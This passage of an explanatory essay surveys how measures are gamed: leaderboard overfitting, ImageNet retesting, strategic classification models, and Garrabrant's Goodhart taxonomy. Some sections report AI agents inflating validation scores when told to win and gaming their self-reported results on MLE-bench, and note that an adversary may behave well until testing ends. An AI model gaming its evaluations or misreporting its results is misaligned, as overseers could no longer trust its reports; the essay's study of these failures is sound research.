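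They also question whether limiting the reuse of test sets does any good. Their data can't settle that, because Kaggle already limited how often people could submit. More importantly, its contestants had almost nothing to gain from an inflated public score. Wacky boosting would have wasted their submissions and left them with a useless model when the private scores came out. Frankel and Kartik's formula predicts almost no inflation when the reward is that small. The Kaggle study is good evidence that ordinary work seldom overfits a large holdout set by accident, but it is much weaker evidence about people who would be rewarded for a high public score.

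### New photographs for an old test

Image-recognition researchers did have something to gain from a public score. For most of the 2010s, their main benchmark was ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a model has to sort into 1,000 categories. They published results on the same 50,000 test images year after year, with no private test set to check whether a high score was luck. They probably tuned their models even more to CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, because experiments on it took little computing power.

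Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They collected photographs from the same sources as the original teams and gave human labellers nearly the same instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on the new test sets.

Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. By one measure, the ImageNet drop equalled about five years of progress. However, the models' ranking hardly changed.

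| ImageNet model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet, from the end of the period, led AlexNet, from 2012, by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the models, each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, because they came after more rounds of tuning.

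Recht and colleagues separate three possible causes for the fall in everyone's accuracy. The first is random variation in which images they collected, but with 10,000 images this should rarely exceed one percentage point. The second is adaptive overfitting. The third is that the new images came from a slightly different population, despite the care taken to match the old one.

Recht and colleagues tested this last possibility by changing how they selected images. Several labellers had judged whether each candidate photograph belonged to its category. On the photographs that labellers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On a set that matched the original images' selection rates as closely as possible, it was 11.8 points lower. All the images in both sets had correct labels. A choice that most readers of a benchmark would never notice therefore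 moved accuracy by 14 points, enough to account for the fall.

This makes a difference in difficulty the likelier explanation, but it doesn't completely rule out overfitting by the researchers. If tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the order of the models and the gaps between them would be the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say excluding that possibility would probably take new test images from exactly the original population, which nobody had kept.

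### Why so little went wrong

Researchers may have been following the Ladder algorithm without knowing it. Blum and Hardt pointed out that an analyst is in effect running it if she uses the holdout set only to check whether her latest model clearly beats her previous best. She ignores the scores of models that don't, whereas wacky boosting depends on using many scores that are only slightly better than chance.

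The models were also very similar. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and measured how often both were right or both were wrong about the same image. If their mistakes had been independent, the models would have agreed on 62% of images, but they agreed on 85%. Two models that make the same mistakes also get lucky on the same images, so choosing between them adds little luck to the winner's score. Wacky boosting, by contrast, depends on having many lists whose luck is independent.

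Mania and colleagues calculate that, with 50,000 test images, standard theory already guarantees measured accuracy to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, for about 257,000 models of typical ImageNet quality. Similarity between models raises that number roughly fourfold. Both figures assume that nobody chose the models by looking at earlier scores, so they better explain why it is safe to test many models than why it is safe to choose them adaptively. Mania and colleagues regard similarity as one of several explanations that work together. Another is that a large number of categories makes random guessing less useful.

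AI agents have recently allowed a more direct experiment, because an experimenter can erase an agent's memory but not a human researcher's. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let one agent develop models on eight datasets while consulting a validation set, which served as the public leaderboard. Another agent then summarised the winning strategy in a very short message. A fresh agent received only this message and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model. A message of 32 tokens, or word fragments, was largely enough. So little text can't carry much detail about individual validation cases, so most of the first agent's success must have come from choices that work in general.

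They also tried a stricter version of the Ladder, which told the agent only whether each new model beat the previous best. The agent did as well with this one bit of feedback as with full scores, and sometimes better. In a run of 50 submissions with at most seven improvements, checked on 5,000 cases, the final score is guaranteed to be within 4.7 points of the true score at 95% confidence. This is much more useful than the original theorem's guarantee for a contest of similar size.

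Then Bertran and colleagues gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score, whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. Fresh agents working from short messages could not reproduce these false gains. Because the experiment changed both access and instructions, it can't show which mattered more. It does show that the same agent can produce accurate scores in one setting and badly inflated ones in another. Good results under ordinary use are therefore weak evidence of what happens when someone sets out to win.

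Agents may overfit even without such instructions. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark made of Kaggle contests. Choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because choosing by test score favors submissions that scored well by luck. But *AIRA_2* also attributes the gap to repeated use of the validation set and to agents gaming their self-reported results.

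### Rankings instead of scores

Models' accuracy on ImageNet did not carry over to new photographs, but their ranking did, so perhaps the ranking was always the useful part of the benchmark. Hardt defends this position in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calling rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming. His best evidence is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy material from the web and made as unlike ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

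As in the college admission example, coaching can distort the ranking only when some competitors get more of it than others. ImageNet researchers all trained on the same images and tuned against the same test, so any inflation probably affected their models' scores about equally.

A ranking doesn't show whether a model is good enough to use. A hospital choosing software to read scans would want to know that accuracy might be 72% rather than 83%, even if the same product still ranked first. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* makes a similar distinction between a benchmark that points towards better models and one that certifies a level of ability. It adds that the first kind also needs evidence that it works, since a faulty benchmark can mislead a whole field. Researchers have provided that evidence for ImageNet by building new test sets and checking the rankings on them.

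Hardt doesn't extend his defence to today's language models. The introduction to an October 2026 interview with him in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, reports that he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives three reasons why the earlier stability has gone.

Language models train on huge collections of text from the internet, and evaluators usually don't know what was in them. A weaker model can outrank a stronger one because it has seen far more material resembling the test. Coaching damages a ranking when it is unequal in this way. Hardt's remedy is to prepare all the models equally by giving them the same additional training on material for the task before testing them.

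Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates a problem known from voting theory. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks, B beats A on two, and the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A wins, with an average of 1.4 against 1.6. If a weak model C then enters and comes last on A's three tasks but second on B's two, A drops to third on those two. A's average place becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now wins even though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders, and he argues that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes. A developer who understood the rule could enter a model like C on purpose.

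The third difficulty would remain even if nobody gamed anything. As models become more capable than the people who mark their answers, evaluators increasingly use other models as judges, and these models are biased towards their own answers. Statisticians can correct some of the bias with a small number of reliable human labels. But when the new model is at least as good as its judge, Hardt writes, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

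## Should the scoring rule be published? Models of strategic behaviour from 2016 on

Kaggle kept most of its hidden labels out of reach until a contest closed, so nobody could win by tuning to the public score. A bank that scores loan applicants has less protection, because customers can tell each other who got a loan and regulators in some fields require firms to disclose their rules. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) worked out how well an evaluator can do when everyone knows the rule. The paper, published in 2016, gave its name to the study of decision rules for people who know the rule and can change the data it uses.

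"Strategic Classification" (2016) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school could select pupils by the number of books at home, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books.

The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury, the evaluator, moves first and publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects a person on the basis of recorded facts called features. Contestant starts with features x and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to her and rejection −1. If the rule would reject her as she is, she switches to the cheapest acceptable y, provided the change costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability of judging correctly,

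Pr[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)],

where Δ(x) stands for the features Contestant presents and h(x) for whether she was qualified to begin with. Jury knows the costs, so it can predict the response to every possible rule and publish the one that works best after people have responded.

Finding that rule can take a lot of computation. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for cases like the books, where each set of features has a price and a change costs the difference between two prices. For more general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that roughly reflected what a spammer loses by changing a message. For instance, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of sending the message. The method beat a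 standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function was inaccurate.

### Moving the pass mark

Suppose an applicant is qualified if she would score 50 or more on a test without special preparation. Passing is worth the effort of adding 10 points to her score, but not 11, and the effort teaches her nothing. With a pass mark of 50, unqualified applicants who would have scored between 40 and 49 make the effort and pass. An evaluator who foresees this sets the mark at 60. An applicant with 49 would now need 11 more points and doesn't try, while one with 50 needs 10 and gets in. The evaluator therefore passes all the qualified applicants and no others, even though everyone knows the rule.

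The qualified applicants bear the burden of this accuracy. If there is one applicant at each whole score from 0 to 99, the ten between 50 and 59 have to raise their scores by a total of 55 points. They do so only to stay ahead of unqualified people, who end up not gaming the test. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that more cautious rules of this kind benefit the institution at the expense of the people it judges. Their measure of the harm, social burden, is the average cost a qualified person must bear to be sure of acceptance. Here it is 1.1 points, or 55 points spread over 50 qualified people.

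The mark of 60 sorts applicants correctly only because they can all add the same number of points. Suppose instead that half can add as many as 20 points and the other half only 5, with one applicant of each kind at every score.

| Pass mark | Unqualified people who pass (can add 20) | Qualified people who fail (can add 5) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 60 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
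| 65 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 70 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

At a mark of 60, people who would naturally score 40 to 49 get in if they can add 20 points, while people who would score 50 to 54 fail if they can add only 5. Because applicants are spread evenly over the scores, moving the mark changes who suffers from the mistakes but not how many there are. An evaluator who could tell the two kinds of applicant apart would make no mistakes, using a mark of 70 for those who can add 20 points and 55 for those who can add 5. Hardt and colleagues' method cannot do this because it assumes that how hard gaming is for an applicant depends only on recorded features, and gaming ability usually isn't recorded.

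If most applicants are of one kind, the evaluator makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the pass mark that suits that majority, and all the errors then fall on the minority. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, found the same pattern in a family of examples. A single published pass mark was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, whether the minority found gaming easier or harder.

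### Relying less on the score

An evaluator who isn't limited to passing or failing people can also make rewards depend less on the score. For example, a college that gives scholarships in proportion to test scores can make the amount rise less with each extra point. Frankel and Kartik calculate how much smaller that increase should be.

The college wants the scholarship to match the applicant's real preparation G. Let β be the amount by which an extra point raises the scholarship, so that each applicant again inflates her score by m × β × γ. Take the manipulability m to be 1, and let G and the gaming ability γ be unrelated, each with variance 1. Once the college has corrected for the average inflation, its average squared error is

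(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first part is large when the scholarship responds too little to real preparation. The second part comes from gaming, and it grows quickly with β because a higher β makes people inflate their scores more and also passes more of that inflation on to the scholarship.

| What the college does | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the test | 0 | 1 |
| Relies on data from before anyone gamed the test | 1 | 1 |
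| Re-estimates β until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best β | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A college that relies on its old data does no better here than one that gives everybody the same scholarship. Re-estimating removes most of the error. The college can reduce it by about another 9% by giving the score less weight than its own data seem to justify.

Frankel and Kartik explain this by comparing two effects of lowering β slightly from 0.68. At 0.68 the college already makes the best use of the scores it receives, so a small reduction does almost no harm. The reduction also weakens the incentive to game, which makes every score more informative, and this gain is larger than the harm.

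The college must then keep β at 0.59, even though a fresh analysis of its data would suggest raising it to 0.74. If it raised β, the next applicants would game the test more and the benefit of the lower β would disappear. A college with many competitors may be unable to keep β low, because ignoring useful information about applicants puts it at a disadvantage. The same is true of a bank that ignores part of a credit record. Frankel and Kartik's advice therefore suits an evaluator with market power, such as a large search engine, or a government that can impose a rule on everyone.

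The advice also assumes that gaming ability has no value to the evaluator. If the ability to prepare for a test also helps students at college, and the college cares enough about it, the best β can be higher than the re-estimated one. Frankel and Kartik consider only scholarships that rise in a straight line with the score. They describe their model as deliberately stylised but mention that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested a related method, which uses several features, in a field experiment.

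Re-estimating doesn't always converge on one value. Starting from 1, the college gets successive estimates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, which approach 0.68. If the score were three times as easy to manipulate, the estimates would end up alternating indefinitely between about 0.87 and 0.13, while the best β to commit to would be one third. Performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers the general problem in which a prediction changes people's behaviour, and with it the data for the next prediction. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data that people produce under it, as 0.68 is in the first case, though committing to 0.59 there would give a smaller error. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) applies the idea of stability to strategic classification, where finding the best rule outright is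 computationally intractable.

### Rewarding real effort

Some students who hear about a test will study for it, so it is too pessimistic to assume, as the models described so far do, that every response to the rule is wasted effort. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) let people choose between effort that the evaluator values and effort that only raises the score.

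In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each. An hour spent on cheating in the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour spent looking up homework answers online adds 3 points to the homework alone. A student who cared about only one mark would cheat. But if the two marks are added with equal weight, an hour of study adds 4 points to the total and an hour of cheating adds 3. If these rates stay constant, studying earns the best grade as long as neither mark makes up more than two thirds of it.

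Now suppose an hour of study adds only 1 point to each mark. A student could replace it with 20 minutes of each kind of cheating, get the same marks, and have 20 minutes left. No weighting can prevent this, and neither can any more complicated formula in which higher marks always lead to a better grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever this kind of substitution is impossible, some weighted sum of the marks will make students put all their effort into studying, and a computer can find the weights efficiently.

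Kleinberg and Raghavan's result helps with the disagreement between Campbell and Ridgway over whether several imperfect indicators are better than one. Extra indicators help if honest work raises several of them while each trick raises only one. They suggest that a review website could use this to rank restaurants. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in at its door, but better food improves both its reviews and its visitor numbers.

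The teacher needs to know how every activity, including cheating, affects every mark. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions in which people may not fully know the rule, and both they and the evaluator may be unsure which activities lead to which results.

### Telling improvement from gaming

A software company might notice that good programmers contribute more to open-source projects and start to favour applicants with many contributions. Applicants would respond by contributing more. This would improve the applicants if contributing teaches people to program, but would only make the measure worse if good programmers just happen to like contributing. The company's old hiring records could look the same in both cases.

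Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use this example to define the difference. Let Y be the quality that the evaluator cares about, here programming skill. Then

improvement = average Y after people respond to the rule − average Y before.

The rule encourages improvement if the result is above zero and gaming otherwise. No single set of records contains the comparison this definition requires, because the company never sees how skilled the same applicants would have been under a different rule.

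They then proved that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. Anybody with a reliable procedure for designing such rules could recover the causal relationships by applying it to a series of suitably chosen problems. This holds even if people respond only approximately in their own best interest. The company cannot learn whether contributing improves skill from more hiring records if they show only that the two go together. It might find out by paying a random half of a group of programmers to contribute for six months, then testing everyone's skill.

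Miller and colleagues show that a company can avoid the problem without scoring only things that cause skill, such as training. Suppose that training makes people more skilled, and that skilled people produce better portfolios. A better portfolio doesn't cause skill, but if the easiest way to improve a portfolio involves more training, a company that scores only portfolios will still get better programmers. The company therefore has to know how much effort each way of improving the score takes, as well as what causes skill.

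*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that sorting recorded features into causal and non-causal ones is sometimes meaningless. People often change something the evaluator can't observe, and the recorded feature changes as a result. An exam score, for example, can rise because a student studied or because she cheated. This is a good objection to rules of thumb based on the type of feature, but a weaker one to the definition of improvement, which depends only on what happens to the student's ability. Some of the expensive preparation for the Brazilian entrance exam may have been improvement in that sense, which would help explain why the high-stakes scores predicted college results better.

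### The case for secrecy and for lotteries

If applicants didn't know the pass mark and didn't change their behaviour to meet it, the evaluator could leave it at 50. The evaluator would make no mistakes and applicants would waste no effort, a better result than any published mark achieves. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but don't consider it a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. In Germany, campaigners asked people to donate their data so that the campaigners could reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit score.

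An evaluator can also create uncertainty openly, by announcing that chance will play a part and even publishing the odds. Frankel and Kartik mention work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) on jobs with several tasks, where randomised rewards can reduce gaming and improve effort. A worker who doesn't know which task will count has a reason to work on all of them.

Braverman and Garg analyse lotteries for decisions to accept or reject. In the pass-mark example where anyone can add 10 points, suppose the evaluator replaces the mark of 60 with a lottery. The chance of passing is zero at a score of 44 and rises by one eleventh with each point, reaching certainty at 55. A pass is worth less than the effort of adding 11 points, so raising the chance by one eleventh isn't worth the effort of adding one point, and nobody games the test.

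Out of 100 applicants, the lottery will on average pass about 1.4 who are unqualified and fail about 1.4 who are qualified. The published mark of 60 makes no such mistakes, but it requires 55 points of effort from qualified applicants, which is worth at least five passes to them. If a mistake counts as much as the value of one pass, the lottery is better. Braverman and Garg measure efficiency this way, as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste. They prove that, when the effort needed to raise a score follows the same simple formula for everyone, a rule under which nobody games is always among the most efficient.

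A lottery can also be more accurate if the evaluator cannot raise the pass mark. A test might have only two possible scores, 1 and 2, with half the applicants naturally getting each. Only those who naturally get a 2 are qualified, and turning a 1 into a 2 costs half of what a pass is worth. Under any fixed rule, both groups get the same decision, so half the decisions are wrong. If the evaluator instead passes everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1, nobody gains by cheating, and 75% of the decisions are correct.

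As with Frankel and Kartik's scholarships, the evaluator has to keep a promise it will later want to break. Once applicants have taken the test without gaming it, the evaluator could judge them more accurately by cancelling the lottery and passing everyone with 50 or more. Applicants who expect this will game the test after all. Braverman and Garg proved that every lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation. A lottery may also face legal obstacles because it can treat two identical applicants differently.

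Braverman and Garg's alternative is to give the evaluator noisier information, for instance by restricting what it may ask. An evaluator that has only a noisy score can't go back to using the exact one. In some of their examples, noise makes decisions more accurate overall and equally accurate for groups that differ in how hard it is for them to game the score. All of these results are for decisions based on a single score, not on several features.

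### What people do when they have to guess

Keeping a scoring rule secret works only if people don't act on their guesses about it. Suppose the evaluator sets a secret pass mark of 60 and applicants believe it is 59. Their guess is wrong about only one score in a hundred, but the nine qualified applicants with scores from 50 to 58 all raise them to exactly 59 and fail, as does the one who already had 59. None of these ten would have failed if the mark had been published. If applicants instead believe the mark is 61, only one qualified person fails, the applicant with 50, because she thinks she can't reach it.

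In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to a guess at the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the published rule. Small errors in the guess can have large effects because gaming moves people to just above the mark they expect, where the guess and the real rule are most likely to disagree. The price must be positive if the share of people whose result changes because of secrecy is more than twice the published rule's error rate, as in the example, where that share is 10% and the published rule makes no errors. The price can also be negative if wrong guesses cancel out mistakes in the rule.

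In one simulation with bell-curved scores, each person learned the rule from a sample of other people's results. Keeping the rule secret raised its error rate by about 50 percentage points when the samples were very small. The increase was still about 30 points when people's guesses matched the rule in almost every case.

Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They treated its risk ratings as correct, applied Hardt and colleagues' method to six features that borrowers could change, and calculated how borrowers would respond. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the error rate when borrowers had seen few other decisions. It still added about 4 points when each had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than any real borrower is likely to see.

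Prosper's data include a social network, so the researchers could simulate what each user would learn from friends and friends of friends. One user would have got a loan with her true details, but lenders had turned down nearly everyone she knew, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details, and lost the loan. Another had well-informed contacts, correctly concluded that she would qualify, and changed nothing. When users saw few decisions, keeping the rule secret deprived roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers of a loan they would have got if it had been published. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly object that secrecy in general favours insiders who know how a system works.

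These borrowers are simulated, and the simulated lender's mistake is to use a rule designed for people who know it while hiding it from them. Ghalme and colleagues call such a firm optimistic. They show that a firm that could predict people's guesses could, in principle, design a rule around them. Their results don't cover a lender that keeps an ordinary rule secret and whose customers hardly respond to it.

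Hiding the current rule can also fail when people know the old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models an evaluator that judges people one at a time and learns from its mistakes. Each person responds to a weighted average of past rules, as an applicant might respond to the cut-off scores that universities published in earlier years. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so recent rules count most.

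Hiding the current rule instead of publishing it can multiply the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. In other cases the multiplier is the number of different kinds of people who can make themselves look the same. An evaluator who corrects the rule after a mistake keeps meeting people who are still responding to earlier versions. These are worst-case figures for evaluators who learn without using randomness, when a perfect rule exists, so a typical university wouldn't necessarily make ten times as many mistakes. Part of the harm comes from allowing people to change their features when they have nothing to gain from it, which Shao and colleagues show can cause many extra mistakes even under a published rule.

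### Publishing part of the rule

Since 2024, researchers have shifted from asking whether to publish the scoring rule to asking how much of it to reveal. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the evaluator can truthfully narrow down the possible rules without naming the exact one. A lender might say, for example, that it doesn't consider collateral. Publishing the whole rule sometimes gives better accuracy than hiding it, and in other cases revealing only part of it is best.

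Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, let the evaluator design the rule and the uncertainty about it together. The evaluator publishes a set of possible rules and privately decides which of them to use. Their example is a firm that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms, without saying which. An applicant who is good at only one must prepare for the other or risk failing. If that is too much work, she may not try to game the interview. An applicant who is good at both is already prepared for either interview.

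In one simulation, the evaluator had to use a straight-line rule even though no single straight line could separate the qualified from the unqualified. A rule designed without accounting for gaming judged 62.9% of people correctly. Training for a single published rule raised this to 88.4%, while two possible rules gave 94.5% and three gave 99.2%. The evaluator still applied only one of the three, and the other two mattered only because they discouraged unqualified people from trying. Once people have responded to a single published straight-line rule, its accuracy can't exceed that of the best straight-line rule in a world without gaming. A well-chosen set of possible rules can exceed that limit because of how people respond to it.

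In the experiments, the most accurate results usually came from an intermediate amount of uncertainty. In one simulation, the burden on qualified people fell and then rose as the number of possible rules grew.

Being vague about only the pass mark achieves much less. Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that it has the same effect as changing how hard it is to game a known mark, so it can't raise the highest accuracy an evaluator can reach. Suppose the evaluator announces that the mark is somewhere between 50 and 60, and secretly uses 50. An applicant with 49 would need 60 to be sure of passing, which is too far for her, so she doesn't try. Applicants between 50 and 59 raise their scores to 60, although they would have passed anyway. A published mark of 60 would have the same result, including the wasted effort.

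All of this depends on applicants making an effort only if it guarantees success under every possible rule. An applicant with 49 points who was willing to gamble could add one point and pass. Nobody has shown that real applicants are as cautious as those in the model, and Hikri and Rosenfeld simulated the behaviour even where they used real data about people.

In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to federated learning, in which organisations train an AI model together without pooling their data. They measure how open such a system is to gaming by the largest increase in score that one participant can get for each unit of harm to the model's real usefulness. They recommend combining public and private tests with audits and penalties. Gaming continues if penalties are too weak, but overly strong penalties also discourage useful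 cooperation such as sharing data.

### Moves that the models leave out

The standard model assumes that people know the rule perfectly and always choose the best response. In the pass-mark example, it predicts that nobody will score between 50 and 59, because everyone in that range moves to exactly 60. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that real data often don't show such sudden jumps. Real people are usually less well informed and less consistent than the model assumes.

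They can also be more inventive. In all these models, the ways of raising a score are fixed before the evaluator chooses a rule, and in most of them the evaluator knows how much effort each one takes. If a tutor then discovers how to add 15 points for the effort that used to add 10, a mark of 60 lets in everyone who would naturally score 45 or more. The evaluator chose the best mark for the old method and could not have calculated the effect of the new one. Wacky boosting was a discovery of this kind. It let contestants climb a leaderboard with much less effort than changing one answer at a time, without any change to the contest rules.

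Contestant can change her features but not the rule. A student who gets into the teacher's electronic gradebook has more freedom. If an hour of altering marks adds 3 points to both the test and the homework, and an hour of study adds 2 points to both, altering marks raises her grade more whatever weights the teacher chooses. Kleinberg and Raghavan's method would correctly show that no weighting makes study the better choice, but only if the teacher had included tampering with the gradebook in the list of activities. If the student can also rewrite the formula that turns marks into a final grade, the weights the teacher announced no longer affect her grade, and the teacher needs to make the gradebook more secure.

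## Sorting the failures: the four-part classification of 2017 and its critics

In every model of strategic behaviour described so far, somebody responds to the rule, but measures also fail when nobody does. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, classifies both kinds of failure together. It lists four ways a measure can diverge from its goal and illustrates each with the link between height and basketball skill.

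Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure equals the goal plus noise, as with luck in the college admission test. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but in Garrabrant's example the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer would probably not play as well. A team that knows only the candidates' heights should still pick the tallest. Garrabrant recommends looking for a measure that follows the goal more closely. To estimate how good the winner really is, an evaluator can check a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's, such as performance on a holdout set in machine learning.

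Extremal Goodhart occurs when people select cases unlike those in which they observed the link between the measure and the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk, and a basketball scout who extrapolated from ordinary heights would have badly overrated him. The remedy is to choose a high score but not the most extreme one. *Embedded Agency* describes a precise version, quantilization, which means choosing at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options. If the measure overrates the options in that set by c on average, it overrates the chosen one by at most c/f on average. The marking bug that adds 50 points to one script in a thousand causes an average error of 0.05 points. Choosing at random from the top tenth of scripts limits the average error from the bug to 0.5 points, while always choosing the top script in a thousand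 allows an error of 50 points.

Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. A person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow makes this mistake. In Garrabrant's model, the goal causes the measure, or some third factor causes both, so the two move together until somebody changes the measure directly. The problem does not arise if the evaluator only chooses among existing cases. An evaluator who has to change something should first work out what causes what.

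Adversarial Goodhart requires another party that has a different goal, knows which measure the evaluator uses, and arranges for high scores to coincide with that goal. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Garrabrant assumes that the two goals compete for the same resources, so one side's gain tends to be the other's loss.

Garrabrant had almost no remedy for this type, admitting that "we understand very little about how to do this". An employer might keep its staff from gaming a measure by not telling them what it is, but Garrabrant thought secrecy was unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary. The only other idea was to pick a very simple measure and optimise it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. For example, a complicated search for a way to reach Mars might return a plan that succeeds but also kills everyone.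 If speed is the only criterion, a plan with anything extra in it should lose to a faster one without it. Garrabrant stressed that this was not a good solution either, since the fastest trip might involve acceleration that no passenger could survive.

According to *Embedded Agency*, the four types tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. An evaluator who has dealt with the early types may therefore see no sign of the adversarial type. Adversaries also have a reason to behave well until testing is over.

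Garrabrant called the adversarial type the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. The British evidence from the 1970s gives this claim only limited support, because companies could redeposit their loans without knowing about the measure.

### Misalignment and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant divided the adversarial type by the source of the other party's motive. In adversarial misalignment, the other party already has its own goal and exploits the evaluator's known measure to pursue it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives an example from electricity markets that set prices with a known formula. A company that owns power plants can legally schedule maintenance so that the formula produces prices in its favour, as Enron did.

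In a cobra effect, the evaluator creates the motive by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India began breeding cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. The altered answer sheets in Chicago also fit this description, since teachers had little reason to alter them until scores affected their jobs. An evaluator can weaken a cobra effect by offering a smaller reward, but this will not help against a party whose motive came from somewhere else.

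Manheim and Garrabrant's model of misalignment shows how one party can profit from another's measure without changing any score. The regulator's measure and the agent's measure are

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A × X,

where G_R and G_A are the two parties' goals and X is an error in the regulator's measure. The agent chooses its own measure after seeing the regulator's.

Suppose a company is looking for an office and an estate agent draws up the shortlist. G_R is +1 if an office suits the staff. X is +1 if it photographs well, which impresses the company but doesn't matter to the staff. G_A is +1 if letting it earns the agent a high commission. Each variable is −1 otherwise, and there is one office for each of the eight combinations of values.

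| Suits staff, G_R | Photographs well, X | High commission, G_A | Company's score, G_R + X | Agent's score, G_A × X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

If the company could choose from all eight offices, it would pick one of the two that score 2, and the agent would get a high commission half the time. Instead, the agent shortlists only the four offices where G_A × X is +1. Two of these pay a high commission and two a low one, so an auditor who looked at the shortlist would find no bias. But only one office on it scores 2, and that one pays a high commission, so the company picks it and the agent gets a high commission every time.

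Manheim calls this "optimization theft" and describes the agent's choice of measure as "purely parasitic", because it is useless to the agent unless the company then makes its selection. In general, this is true only if X averages zero, as it does here. The theft does the company no harm in this case, because it still gets an office that suits its staff.

The company does worse if the goals conflict. Suppose an office pays a high commission exactly when it doesn't suit the staff. The same rule now leaves the agent with unsuitable offices that photograph well and suitable ones that photograph badly. All of them score 0, so the company does no better than if it chose at random.

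### Overlapping categories

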